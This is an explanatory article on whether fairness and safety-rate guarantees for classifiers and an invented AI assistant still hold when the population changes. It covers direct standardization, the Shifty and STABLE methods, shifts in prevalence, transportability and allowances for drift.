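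Two teams reran the experiments in 2023. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, used the original code and about 80 hours of computing. Their results supported the fairness guarantee, but they could not verify the claim that Shifty loses no accuracy when it has enough data. A fair comparison was difficult because Shifty and the other methods train different kinds of classifiers with different optimizers.

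The other team was Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of “Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift”*. They added a new dataset and another type of classifier, and Shifty again never returned an unfair model. In the summary published with their code, they report a 3% loss of accuracy compared with the other fairness methods and treat this as support for a claim of minor loss, though the original claim was of no loss. They did not find enough evidence that more training data prevents Shifty from returning "no solution found".

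Later results are much less favorable on accuracy. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) compared their own method with Shifty when shares were known only within intervals. On the Adult data, Shifty's accuracy was up to 30 percentage points below that of a model with no fairness constraint. On Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, it returned no solution in up to five of ten runs at some fairness limits. Developers of a rival method have little reason to tune Shifty well, but the gap is too large to dismiss. There is good evidence that Shifty rarely returns an unfair model when its assumptions hold, but only weak evidence that it can do this without reducing accuracy or failing to return a solution.

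### When the target's shares are completely unknown

A developer who releases a model for anyone to download cannot put useful limits on the group shares. A guarantee is still possible. Let M be the highest within-group rate. For any shares that are zero or more and add up to 1,

Σ t_g × r_g ≤ Σ t_g × M = M

No mixture of groups has a higher rate than a population made up entirely of the worst-served group, whose rate is M. A cap therefore holds for every possible composition if and only if it holds in every group. When the groups' shares are limited, the worst composition contains as many people as allowed from the worst-served group, then as many as possible from the next worst, and so on.

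Developers can also train for this case. Taturyan and colleagues point out that Group DRO, a training method that minimizes the loss in the worst-served group, is equivalent to minimizing the worst loss over all possible mixtures of the groups.

For the invented assistant, the exact 95% upper bounds are 0.7% for users under 30, 1.3% for the middle group and 5.2% for older users. The largest of these, 5.2%, is a valid 95% bound for every composition. It can be wrong only if the bound for the group that is truly worst-served is too low, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. This holds even though there can be up to a 15% chance that at least one of the three bounds is wrong.

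Bounds that will be used together need a correction, because an error in any of them could matter. Suppose the developer publishes the three bounds so that each customer can combine them using its own group shares. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% chance of error among the groups, which gives each bound a confidence of 98.3%. The bounds rise to about 0.8%, 1.4% and 5.5%, and all three hold together with at least 95% confidence. A customer with the target's shares would calculate 2.9%, compared with 2.5% from a bound designed for those shares. The 2.9% is higher because it allows for all three rates being at their upper limits at once, which is unlikely when the groups' sampling errors are independent. But the developer needs only one test for any number of customers, whatever their mix of users.

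Requiring the cap in every group takes many more cases than requiring it overall. Even with no unsafe answers, supporting a 1.5% cap takes 199 cases overall, but 1,990 if the cap must hold in each of ten groups. Real systems give some unsafe answers, so they need many more. A good system is also more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 90% chance of passing in each of ten groups, independently, its chance of passing in all of them is only 35%.

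The 5.2% bound may also be more cautious than the real risk warrants, because it describes a service whose users are all 60 or over. If every plausible customer has at most 50% of its users aged 60 or over and at least 10% under 30, the bound is the 3.0% calculated earlier. Even rough knowledge of who might use a system can therefore lower the bound more than a lot of additional testing would.

### The overall rate as a straight line

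With only two groups, the effect of composition is easy to draw. Let π be the share of group 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the rates of positive decisions in groups 0 and 1. The overall positive rate is

P(π) = (1 − π) × r₀ + π × r₁ = r₀ + π × (r₁ − r₀)

This is direct standardization for two groups. The overall rate is linear in π, with slope r₁ − r₀, and the size of that slope is the demographic parity gap. In an example from Taturyan and colleagues, a model makes positive decisions for 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, so its overall rate falls by 4 points for every 10-point increase in group 1's share. The slope is zero only if the two groups have equal rates, so a model satisfies demographic parity exactly when its overall positive rate is the same for every composition, provided the within-group rates are stable.

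Taturyan and colleagues use this result to redefine fairness as stability, so that a model is fair to the extent that its predictions do not change when the group composition does. An ordinary fairness limit, such as a parity gap of at most 5 points, then also guarantees that the overall positive rate varies by no more than 5 points across all compositions, and by no more than 1 point if group shares move by 20 points.

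It does not guarantee where that rate lies, however. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving 10% of every group or 90% of every group. Taturyan and colleagues' method, STABLE, therefore tries to keep the overall rate close to a chosen target rate t across a range of compositions. It trains 30 classifiers on versions of the data reweighted to different group shares, then looks for the most accurate mixture of them that satisfies

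average over π of (P(π) − t)² ≤ d

where d is a limit that the user sets. The average on the left equals the variance of the overall rate across compositions plus the squared distance between its mean and t. Limiting the average therefore controls both the slope of the line and its height.

The resulting guarantee holds with high probability for every share π′ in the range at once:

|P(π′) − t| ≤ (√d + error terms) × (1 + |π′ − μ| / σ)

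Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the shares considered in training. The error terms reflect the limited data and the limited number of compositions the method checks. If the shares are spread evenly over the range, the last factor rises from 1 in the middle to 2.73 at either end, so the guarantee is weakest for populations that consist almost entirely of one group.

In practice the guarantee is very loose. With 10,000 cases from two equally large groups, shares ranging from 2% to 98%, and the 60 compositions that the experiments checked, the formula allows the overall rate to be about 26 points from its target in the middle of the range and 71 points at the ends, at 95% confidence. Checking more compositions would tighten this without more data, but the term for limited data alone is about 10 points before the last factor multiplies it.

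For a finished model, the straight line gives a much tighter guarantee. The rate is furthest from t when everyone belongs to the same group, so it is enough to measure the two within-group rates on fresh data. With 5,000 cases in each group, both measurements will be within about 1.6 percentage points of the true rates with 95% confidence. STABLE is more useful for finding a model whose rate stays close to t at every group mix than for certifying one.

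Its best test used real differences between populations instead of resampled data. Taturyan and colleagues trained models on survey data from California to predict income and applied them in 11 other states, where white residents made up between 68% and 95% of the population. The table shows the results for demographic parity, with every column except accuracy in percentage points. The slope is how much the overall positive rate would change if the white share went from 0% to 100%, according to a straight line fitted to the states.

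| Method | Accuracy | Average parity gap | Slope across states | Largest distance from target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 75.1% | 12.2 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Parity constraint in training | 76.0% | 7.9 | 14.6 | 5.5 |
| Adjustment after training | 75.3% | 4.0 | 21.7 | 6.9 |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 | 4.2 | 40.3 |
| STABLE | 76.4% | 5.2 | 6.7 | 1.5 |

STABLE stayed closest to its target rate in every state and was the most accurate. Shifty had by far the smallest parity gap, the only quantity it is designed to limit, but its overall rate was up to 40 points from the target.

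If the states differed only in their racial composition, the parity gap and the slope would be about the same size in each row. For most of the methods, they differ widely. The model with an adjustment after training had an average parity gap of 4 points, so its positive rate should have changed by about 1 point between the states with the smallest and largest white shares, but it changed by about 6 points along the fitted line. Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between states do not exactly follow their model of a demographic shift. People of the same race in two states can differ in age, occupation and many other things that affect a prediction of their income.

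## Which fairness guarantees change when the population changes?

Populations such as the US states in that last test differ in more than their group shares. A limit on the gap between protected groups can hold under one kind of change and fail under another.

### When only the protected groups' shares change

Suppose a tool screens job applicants, and half of the men and a quarter of the women are qualified. The tool selects 90% of qualified men and 80% of qualified women, but also 10% of unqualified men and 20% of unqualified women. Women then go from 50% of applicants to 80%, while the share who are qualified and the selection rates stay the same within each sex.

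| | Men | Women | Gap | Overall, 50% women | Overall, 80% women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 50% | 35% | 15 points | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| Judged correctly | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 85.0% | 82.0% |
| Selected, among the qualified | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Qualified, among the selected | 90% | 57% | 33 points | 76.5% | 65.8% |

Every overall figure falls, but the gaps stay the same, so a certificate for any gap still holds in the new population with the same confidence bound. Reweighting would not change the certificate, because everyone of the same sex would get the same weight.

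The overall figures need reweighting. Women's weight is their share of applicants in the first two rows and their share of qualified applicants in the third, where it rises from one third to two thirds. Taturyan and colleagues show that their straight-line result also holds for this overall true positive rate, with the gap between the groups' true positive rates as the slope.

All of this assumes a fixed cutoff. Some employers instead invite a fixed fraction of applicants, say the top 15%. Suppose 20% of men and 10% of women get the highest mark, and another 40% of men and 20% of women get the second highest. With equal numbers of men and women, the employer invites exactly those with the highest mark, and the gap between the two groups' invitation rates is 10 points. If 80% of applicants are women, only 12% of all applicants have the highest mark, so the employer fills the remaining places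 with a random eighth of those who have the second highest. It now invites 25% of men and 12.5% of women, so the gap grows to 12.5 points even though the distribution of marks within each group is the same.

### When a second attribute cuts across the groups

Suppose a tool selects 50% of women in cities and 30% of women in rural areas, but 40% of men in both. If half of each sex lives in cities, the tool selects 40% of women and 40% of men, which satisfies demographic parity. If 90% of each sex lives in cities, the tool selects 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 30% = 48% of women but still 40% of men, a gap of 8 percentage points.

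Unlike the age shift in the earlier example, the move toward cities was the same for both sexes. The gap appeared because living in a city helps women and makes no difference to men. With a common city share c,

overall gap = c × gap in cities + (1 − c) × gap in rural areas

In the example, women have a 10-point advantage in cities and men have a 10-point advantage in rural areas, and the two gaps canceled out in the source population. If women had a 5-point advantage in both places, the overall gap would be 5 points whatever share of people lived in cities. A developer who expects such a shift can therefore cap the gap separately in cities and in rural areas. The overall gap then meets the cap too, as long as the same share of women and men live in cities.

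If it isn't, the developer has to standardize each sex's rate with that sex's own city share. The overall shares of women and city residents are not enough to calculate this. If half of all applicants are women and 90% of applicants live in cities, the share of women who live in cities could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, and the predicted gap anywhere from 6 to 10 points.

The prediction is also less precise than the original measurement. If the source test included 500 people in each of the four combinations of sex and place, the standard error of the gap rises from 2.2 points in the source to 2.8 in the target. The predicted gap of 8 points then has a 95% upper bound of about 12.7 points. Shifty can certify a model for this kind of shift.

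### When more people in one group are qualified

A group's prevalence is the share of its members whose correct label is positive. For a medical test, prevalence is the share who have the disease, and for the hiring tool, it is the share who are qualified. Prevalence can rise in one group and not in another, for instance when a training program reaches applicants in only one of them.

Take 1,000 applicants from one group, of whom 300 are qualified. The tool's true positive rate is 0.8, so it selects 240 of them. Its false positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants it selects, is 0.2, so it also selects 140 of the other 700. That makes 380 in all, or 38%. In general,

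acceptance rate = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

This is direct standardization within one protected group, with its qualified and unqualified members as the two subgroups to reweight. Suppose 30% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified at first, and the share in B then rises to 50%.

| | A and B in the source, A in the target | B in the target |
|---|---|---|
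| Prevalence | 30% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Acceptance rate | 38% | 50% |
| Qualified, among the selected | 63% | 80% |

In the source, the tool satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds (equal true positive and false positive rates) and predictive parity (an equal chance that a selected applicant is qualified). In the target it satisfies only equalized odds.

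The new acceptance rates also fail the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) adopted with three other federal agencies. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the most-selected group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 38/50, or 76%. It falls below 80% once B's prevalence passes about 46%.

The rule has exceptions. With 50 applicants in each group, the tool would select 19 from one and 25 from the other. The ratio is the same, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, and the EEOC allows for that. When an employer's own numbers are too small, the agencies may also consider how the same procedure performed "in similar circumstances elsewhere", which means applying evidence from one population to another. For a selection rate, the circumstances are similar only if each group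 has about the same share of qualified applicants in both places. An employer can't determine this from the applicants' race and sex alone.

The guidelines that contain the rule may not last. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they are unconstitutional because they push employers toward race-based decisions. The department also wants plaintiffs to prove that a hiring practice itself, rather than some external factor, caused a disparity. That would be hard to prove against this tool, whose error rates are the same for both groups. OPM, the federal personnel office, has removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind its own interpretive guidelines effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda*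 (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination, would still let people sue over practices with unjustified disparate effects.

### What survives a change in prevalence

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove theorems that establish the pattern in the example. They assume that, within each group, people with the same label have the same distribution of features in the source and target populations. Prevalence may change by a different amount in each group, and the groups' shares of the population may change too.

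Equalized odds then carries over exactly. The tool computes its score from a person's features, so if qualified members of group A have the same features as before, they also have the same scores, and the same fraction of them is above the cutoff. The same is true for every label, group and cutoff. If the tool satisfies equalized odds only approximately, the gaps between groups don't change either, so a 3-point gap in true positive rates stays at 3 points. The source certificate for that gap is valid in the target without adjustment.

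The assumption is strong, though. Asiaee and Aryan give the example of a disease that becomes more common in one demographic group because of environmental factors. Suppose 300 people in 1,000 had the disease and a model detected 80% of them. If 200 more people now have a milder form, and the model detects only 60% of those, its true positive rate for the group falls to 72%. Equalized odds then fails by 8 points if nothing changed in the other group. The move to the cities could also break it if the tool were better at recognizing qualified women in cities than in rural areas. The theorem is also about labels as recorded, and Barrainkua and colleagues point out that equalized odds assumes those labels are free of bias.

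#### Demographic parity

Write Δ for a group's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. The acceptance rate is then the false positive rate plus prevalence × Δ. If two groups have equal acceptance rates both before and after a shift, subtracting one equation from the other leaves

change in A's prevalence × Δ for A = change in B's prevalence × Δ for B

Demographic parity can hold at two different sets of prevalences if the tool selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so that Δ is zero in both groups, but such a tool is useless. For a tool that is better than chance in both groups, parity can hold at both sets only if the two groups' prevalences change in a specific ratio. Asiaee and Aryan therefore call this an impossibility result, meaning that demographic parity cannot generally hold at both.

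Suppose 20% of group A is qualified, and the tool has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 for that group. In group B, 40% are qualified, the true positive rate is 0.56, and the false positive rate is 0.16. The tool selects 32% of each group, so parity holds. If prevalence, the share of a group that is qualified, rises by 20 points in A and 30 points in B, the tool selects 44% of each, and parity still holds. If prevalence doubles in both groups, it selects 44% of A and 48% of B. The doubling is a counterexample to Asiaee and Aryan's remark that parity survives whenever prevalence changes in the same proportion in both groups.

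The theorem is about exact equality, but most guarantees allow some gap. If both groups have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, the parity gap is 0.6 times the difference in prevalence, so a 5-point cap holds until the prevalences are more than 8.3 points apart. With a more accurate tool, whose rates are 0.95 and 0.05, the same cap holds only up to a difference of 5.6 points. A perfect tool selects exactly the qualified, so its parity gap equals the difference in prevalence.

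#### Predictive parity

Predictive parity also drifts, but along a curve. The formula is simplest in odds, meaning the number of qualified people for each unqualified one:

odds among the selected = odds in the group × true positive rate / false positive rate

In the earlier example the last factor is 4, so odds of 3 to 7 in the group become 12 to 7 among the selected, or 63%, and even odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. So predictive parity still holds after a shift only if the odds of being qualified change by the same factor in both groups. Asiaee and Aryan list tools with an equal last factor in both groups as a separate case in their theorem. But an equal last factor doesn't guarantee predictive parity after a shift, since the factor was 4 in both groups of the example and parity still failed by 17 points.

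The chance that a flagged person has the condition is most sensitive to prevalence when the condition is rare. If prevalence rises from 1% to 2%, a tool with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 flags only 0.6 percentage points more of the group, but the chance that a person it flags has the condition nearly doubles, from 3.9% to 7.5%.

### Correcting the model without new labels

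It can take years to learn who repaid a loan or did well in a job, but the features and group membership of people in the target population are often available immediately. Asiaee and Aryan's method uses this unlabeled data to restore demographic parity.

It first estimates each group's prevalence in the target. One option is to solve the acceptance-rate formula backwards:

prevalence = (acceptance rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

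If the tool accepts 50% of group B in the target, B's prevalence is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.6, or 50%. The other option starts with a guess at the prevalence and uses it to adjust each person's probability of being qualified. The average of those probabilities becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the guess barely changes.

The method then corrects the probabilities. When prevalence in a group rises from 30% to 50%, the odds of being qualified go from 3/7 to 1, so the method multiplies the odds of everyone in that group by 7/3. An applicant's 40% probability becomes 61%. Finally, the method sets a cutoff for each group so that both groups have the same acceptance rate, and chooses the rate with the lowest predicted error. It predicts the error by direct standardization again, this time over combinations of group and label.

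Asiaee and Aryan's main test used artificial data in which one group's prevalence rose from 30% to 50% while the other's fell from 50% to 30%. The gaps in the table are in percentage points, and the equalized-odds gap is the gap in true positive rates plus the gap in false positive rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Predictive-parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.7% | 10.6 | 2.9 | 14.4 |
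| New cutoffs only | 81.0% | 2.3 | 14.9 | 23.5 |
| New cutoffs and corrected probabilities | 81.0% | 2.0 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| Cutoffs tuned on labeled target data | 81.8% | 3.7 | 10.4 | 19.6 |

The new cutoffs produced nearly all of the improvement in parity, and the correction added almost nothing. The correction multiplies everyone's odds in a group by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged. A cutoff that accepts the top 40% of the group therefore accepts the same people with or without the correction. The corrected probabilities can only affect which common acceptance rate the method chooses. Asiaee and Aryan acknowledge that choosing the cutoffs matters more for parity, and value the correction mainly for predicting errors without labels.

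The repair raised the equalized-odds gap about fivefold, which broke the only guarantee that would have carried over without a repair. It also requires a separate cutoff for each protected group, and the Office of Legal Counsel objects to this kind of race-based decision in US hiring.

On the Adult census data, with men and women as the groups, the method lost more accuracy when the share of people with high incomes differed more between the groups. When the shares were 20% and 25%, the method cut the parity gap from 14.9 points to 0.4 and lost half a point of accuracy. When they were 15% and 40%, it cut the gap from 18.9 points to 1.3 and lost 2.5 points.

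The shifts were artificial, as in the Shifty experiments, so the steady equalized-odds gap of about 3 points in the artificial data confirms the algebra but does not show that the assumption holds. Asiaee and Aryan also describe a split of medical-expenditure data based on real changes between years, which would have been a harder test, but they report results only for the artificial and Adult data.

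The error bound for the estimated parity gap shrinks as either sample grows, but it contains two constants without stated values, so a developer cannot calculate a certificate from it. The bound also gets worse as Δ gets smaller, because estimating prevalence involves dividing the error in the acceptance rate by Δ. With 500 unlabeled people in a group, the acceptance rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which becomes about 3.7 points of prevalence when Δ is 0.6 and 22 points when Δ is 0.1.

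The developer can check demographic parity more easily by running the tool on a random sample of people from the target population, counting how many people it accepts in each group, and calculating an ordinary confidence interval for the gap in acceptance rates. This requires no labels, no estimate of prevalence and no assumption about what has changed.

### Which guarantees carry over

The ranking of the fairness measures reverses when people's recorded features stay the same but their outcomes change, a form of what Barrainkua and colleagues call concept shift. They give the example of a recommender system whose users develop new interests for reasons the system does not record. A tool that receives the same features makes the same decisions, so demographic parity carries over exactly. Equalized odds and predictive parity may fail, and reweighting old labels cannot reveal the failure.

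In the table, "recompute" means the developer can calculate the target figures from the source results and a few facts about the target. If group shares change, the developer needs the new shares. If the mix within groups changes, the developer needs the share of every combination, such as women in cities, and the rates in each combination must have stayed the same. If prevalence changes, the developer needs each group's new prevalence and, for the overall figures, each group's share. "New data" means the developer needs labeled cases from the target.

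| Guarantee about | Only group shares change | Mix within groups changes | Prevalence changes, features stable for each label and group | Outcomes change, features stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall acceptance rate | Recompute | Recompute | Recompute | Carries over |
| Overall accuracy | Recompute | Recompute | Recompute | New data |
| Demographic parity | Carries over | Recompute | Recompute | Carries over |
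| Equalized odds | Carries over | Recompute | Carries over | New data |
| Predictive parity | Carries over | Recompute | Recompute | New data |

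## When do within-group rates stay the same, and what can be promised if they do not?

Recomputing a figure for the target population works only if the within-group rates measured in the source population still apply there, but real populations rarely differ only in their group shares.

### Why source data cannot test the assumption

Let r_g and t_g be the source rates and target shares as before, and let r′_g be group g's rate in the target. The stable-rate assumption is

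r′_g = r_g for every group g with t_g > 0

If it fails, the prediction from direct standardization is wrong by exactly

actual target rate − predicted target rate = Σ t_g × (r′_g − r_g)

The errors can cancel, as they did earlier when a fall among older users offset a rise in the middle group. But a developer has no reason to expect this, and so has to argue that the rate is stable in each group.

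Source data cannot show that r′_g equals r_g, however much the developer collects, because a source test measures only r_g. Suppose two target countries have the same age shares, but the assistant gives unsafe answers to 4% of older users in one and 12% in the other. The source records would be the same whichever country the developer was about to enter, and census data would not reveal the difference either. The developer needs outcomes from the target, or a good reason to think that whatever produces unsafe answers works the same way in the source and target populations.

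A source test that covers several sites can give a hint about whether within-group rates stay the same. If the rate for older users is 3% in one city and 6% in another, it probably won't be the same everywhere else. Similar rates across the cities would be encouraging, but the cities may share some trait that the target population lacks.

### Age and things that stand in for age

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when the results of an experiment in one population apply to another, a property they call transportability. Their theory is about causal effects, but the same reasoning applies to the rate of unsafe answers in a system test, which is close to an experiment because the evaluator has the system answer everyone in the sample.

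In Pearl and Bareinboim's first example, a randomized trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect at each age, and researchers want to know its overall effect in New York City, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, direct standardization with New York's age shares gives the answer. Pearl and Bareinboim call this a transport formula, and it is one of several.

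Now suppose the trial recorded language skill instead of age. Language skill doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome, but it is related to age, which does. New York has a larger share of skilled speakers. The Los Angeles result applies there without adjustment if the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn the language younger, but it needs adjusting if the difference in skill arises because New Yorkers are older.

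The assistant example shows more clearly how large the error can be. Suppose the assistant gives unsafe answers to 4% of users aged 60 or over and 1% of younger users, and the source's users are split evenly between the two groups. The evaluator did not record age but did record who uses large text, which 80% of the older users and 20% of the younger ones do. Text size has no effect on the answers. The measured rates are therefore 3.4% for users with large text and 1.6% for the rest. In the target, 70% of users have large text.

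| | Source | Target if large text has become popular with the young | Target if the users are older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with large text | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Users aged 60 or over | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| Rate predicted from text size | | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Actual rate | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |

Reweighting by text size gives the same prediction in both cases, which is too high in one and too low in the other, and the evaluator cannot tell from the records which case applies. Even when the target users are older, reweighting by text size corrects only part of the difference, because people with large text are more likely to be old in the target than in the source. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that the choice of formula depends on why the populations differ, which cannot be determined from the data alone.

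A different formula applies when the treatment changes the grouping variable, as when a drug lowers a blood marker that affects a disease. In the drug example, the right weights are the shares of each marker level among people in the target population who take the drug, not among the whole population. A developer who groups conversations by length could have this problem. If poor answers make conversations longer, the developer has to take the lengths from the target population's conversations with this assistant, because the same users may have had shorter conversations with an earlier product.

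Pearl and Bareinboim record such judgments in a diagram. Arrows show what influences what, and an extra square points to each variable whose causes may differ between the two populations. Standardization by age is correct if the only square points to age, and no adjustment is needed if the only square points to language skill. A square that points to the outcome means that the rates at each age may differ. Leaving that square out assumes that they don't, and this assumption has to be defended. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private." A certificate that relies on standardization should therefore include the assumption and the reason for believing it.

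### How a group's rate can change

#### A hidden mix inside the group

Suppose users aged 60 or over ask the assistant routine questions, of which 2% get unsafe answers, and questions about medication, of which 10% do. In the source, 75% of their questions are routine, so the group's rate is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%. In the target, half are about medication, and the rate is 6%. With one question per user, the target's overall rate is

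20% × 0.5% + 40% × 1% + 40% × 6% = 2.9%

The prediction was 2.1%, and the assistant handles each kind of question exactly as it did before.

Like the overall rate, the group's rate is a weighted average, so a hidden characteristic changes it only if the characteristic's share of the group changes and the characteristic affects the system's behavior. A developer who had recorded the type of question could have treated older users' routine and medication questions as two groups, each making up 20% of the target, and predicted 2.9%. Omitting such a characteristic can also reverse a comparison between two systems.

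Much of the drift in a language model's rates must be of this type. A model with fixed weights and settings gives the same range of answers to the same input, wherever the user lives. If its rate in an age group changes, the inputs have changed, or people are recording the groups or judging the answers differently. Judgments can rightly differ, since the same advice about a drug may be safe for one person and dangerous for another.

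#### Groups recorded differently

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. A drop in recorded listening may mean that subscribers are listening less, or that the software failed to match some of them to their records and entered zeros instead. The researchers simulated both cases. For each, they reweighted older data with known outcomes to match the new listening figures, then used the reweighted data to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

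| Cause of the lower listening figures | Average error with reweighting | Average error with no adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| More subscribers who listen little | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Zeros entered for a random half of subscribers | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Reweighting nearly eliminated the error when the population had changed, but made it worse when the records were faulty. Many of the subscribers with false zeros were active and likely to stay, while most subscribers with zeros in the older data were about to leave. Because the faults were simulated, the experiment shows how much damage they can do but not how common they are.

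The invented assistant could have the same problem. Suppose a quarter of the target's older users never enter a birth date, and the service files them under the youngest group by default. The recorded shares would be 30%, 40% and 30%, and the predicted rate would be 1.75% instead of 2.10%. The actual rate in the recorded youngest group would be about 1.7%, more than three times the 0.5% rate for users under 30 in the source test.

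#### A different task or setting

The same people may also use the system differently. They might speak to the assistant instead of typing, or reach it through a pharmacy's website where the operator has told it to keep answers short, which could lead it to omit warnings. Age shares would not reflect these differences. A source test supports a guarantee about the target only if it used the same version of the system with the same instructions, or if the developer has evidence that the differences don't matter.

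#### Rates that depend on the composition

A group's rate can also change because the other groups' shares change. Suppose the assistant would give unsafe answers to 8% of older users, but for every 10,000 conversations overall, staff can check 500 of those with older users, and they correct every unsafe answer they find. In the source, 1,000 of every 10,000 conversations are with older users, so staff check half of them and the rate is 4%. In the target, 4,000 are with older users, so staff check one eighth and the rate is 7%. The overall rate is 3.3%. Dividing users into finer groups would not have helped, because the change in composition itself caused the change in the rate. The employer in the previous section who invited a fixed fraction of applicants had a similar problem.

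People may also respond to the system. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab et al., 2022) models applicants just below a cutoff who change their features to get above it. Another model in the paper has qualifications become more or less common in each group depending on how much people benefit from having them. In both models, using the system changes the population, so deployment may make earlier test results out of date.

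### How often rates hold in real data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined five datasets of US census and traffic records. They trained models in one place or period and applied them in another. To find out why accuracy fell, they compared the model's accuracy in the two populations on people whose features are common in both. A difference there must come from a change in the outcomes of people with the same features, so rates have changed even within very fine groups. The rest of the fall comes from the changed mix of features.

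Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of populations. In 87% of these pairs, changed outcomes accounted for over half of the fall, although the paper's introduction gives 80%. The table shows the eight cases that Liu and colleagues present in detail.

| Prediction | Source and target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Part due to changed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
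| Income | California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health coverage | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Taxi trips | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The last row is the only pure demographic shift. The researchers created it by resampling people from California so that those aged 25 or under made up 80% of the source and 20% of the target. Resampling by a recorded feature cannot change the outcomes of people with the same features, so the 0% was guaranteed. The row does show that a change in age shares alone can lower a model's accuracy by 11 points, and standardization could have predicted that loss.

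The 87% applies only to pairs with a large fall in accuracy, so a developer can't use it to estimate how often rates change in general. But when a model's accuracy did fall sharply in a new place, reweighting would usually have missed most of the problem.

When Liu and colleagues added a feature for how well a person speaks English to the California income model, its fall in accuracy in Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The two populations had different mixes of English proficiency, which the model's original inputs did not record. Liu and colleagues expect such hidden differences to be less common in image and language tasks, where the input usually contains most of what a model needs. That is reassuring for groups defined by the input, such as types of question, but less so for age groups, because age predicts little about what a person will ask.

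Census data analyzed by Chen and colleagues seem to show the opposite. They used about 1.6 million records from all 50 states to score how much each variable had shifted. Between states, race scored 0.255, but the outcome, whether people earned more than $50,000, scored only about 0.0001. Within states from 2014 to 2018, the outcome scored 0.1 and every feature scored below 0.01. Liu and colleagues found that mostly outcomes changed between places, while mostly features changed in their one example over time. Both results can be right, because a large change in a feature may hardly affect a model while a small change in outcomes does it serious damage. The two studies also used different scores, and Liu and colleagues selected the pairs where models did worst. Together, the results rule out a simple rule that rates stay the same over time but change between places, or the reverse.

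Psychology provides a cleaner test, because many laboratories have repeated the same experiments with the same materials. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, used 680 such studies from 65 sites, covering 25 hypotheses. For each hypothesis and every pair of sites, they predicted the result at the target site from the source site's data and the target's demographics, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. They checked how often a 95% prediction interval contained the target's actual result.

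Intervals that ignored differences between sites contained the target site's estimate less than 95% of the time, and so did intervals based on reweighting. The reweighted intervals sometimes contained it even less often, because they understated the remaining uncertainty. In the examples that Jin and colleagues plot, reweighting did not consistently bring the source's estimate closer to the target's. They also cite a study of welfare-to-work programs in which differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

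This is strong evidence against treating a reweighted estimate as exact, since these laboratories were trying to do the same thing. It is weaker evidence about AI systems, because most of the results were treatment effects, which are differences between two averages, and a system's error rate within a group could be more stable or less. Recent work on medical AI mostly doesn't settle this. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents build models for 15 medical prediction tasks and tested five of them on another cohort, hospital or period. Performance varied substantially, but the study did not separate changes in the mix of patients from changes within groups.

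### Adding an allowance for drift

A developer who doubts that rates are exactly stable can still make a weaker promise. If group g's rate rises by at most d_g, then

target rate ≤ Σ t_g × r_g + Σ t_g × d_g

The first sum is the standardized rate, and the second is the allowance for drift. For the assistant tested on 10,000 users, the 95% upper bound on the first sum was about 2.5%. If every group's rate can rise by up to 1 percentage point, the bound on the total becomes about 3.5%, still with 95% confidence, provided the limits on drift are correct. A smaller allowance would not be valid for those limits, because every group's rate might rise by the full amount.

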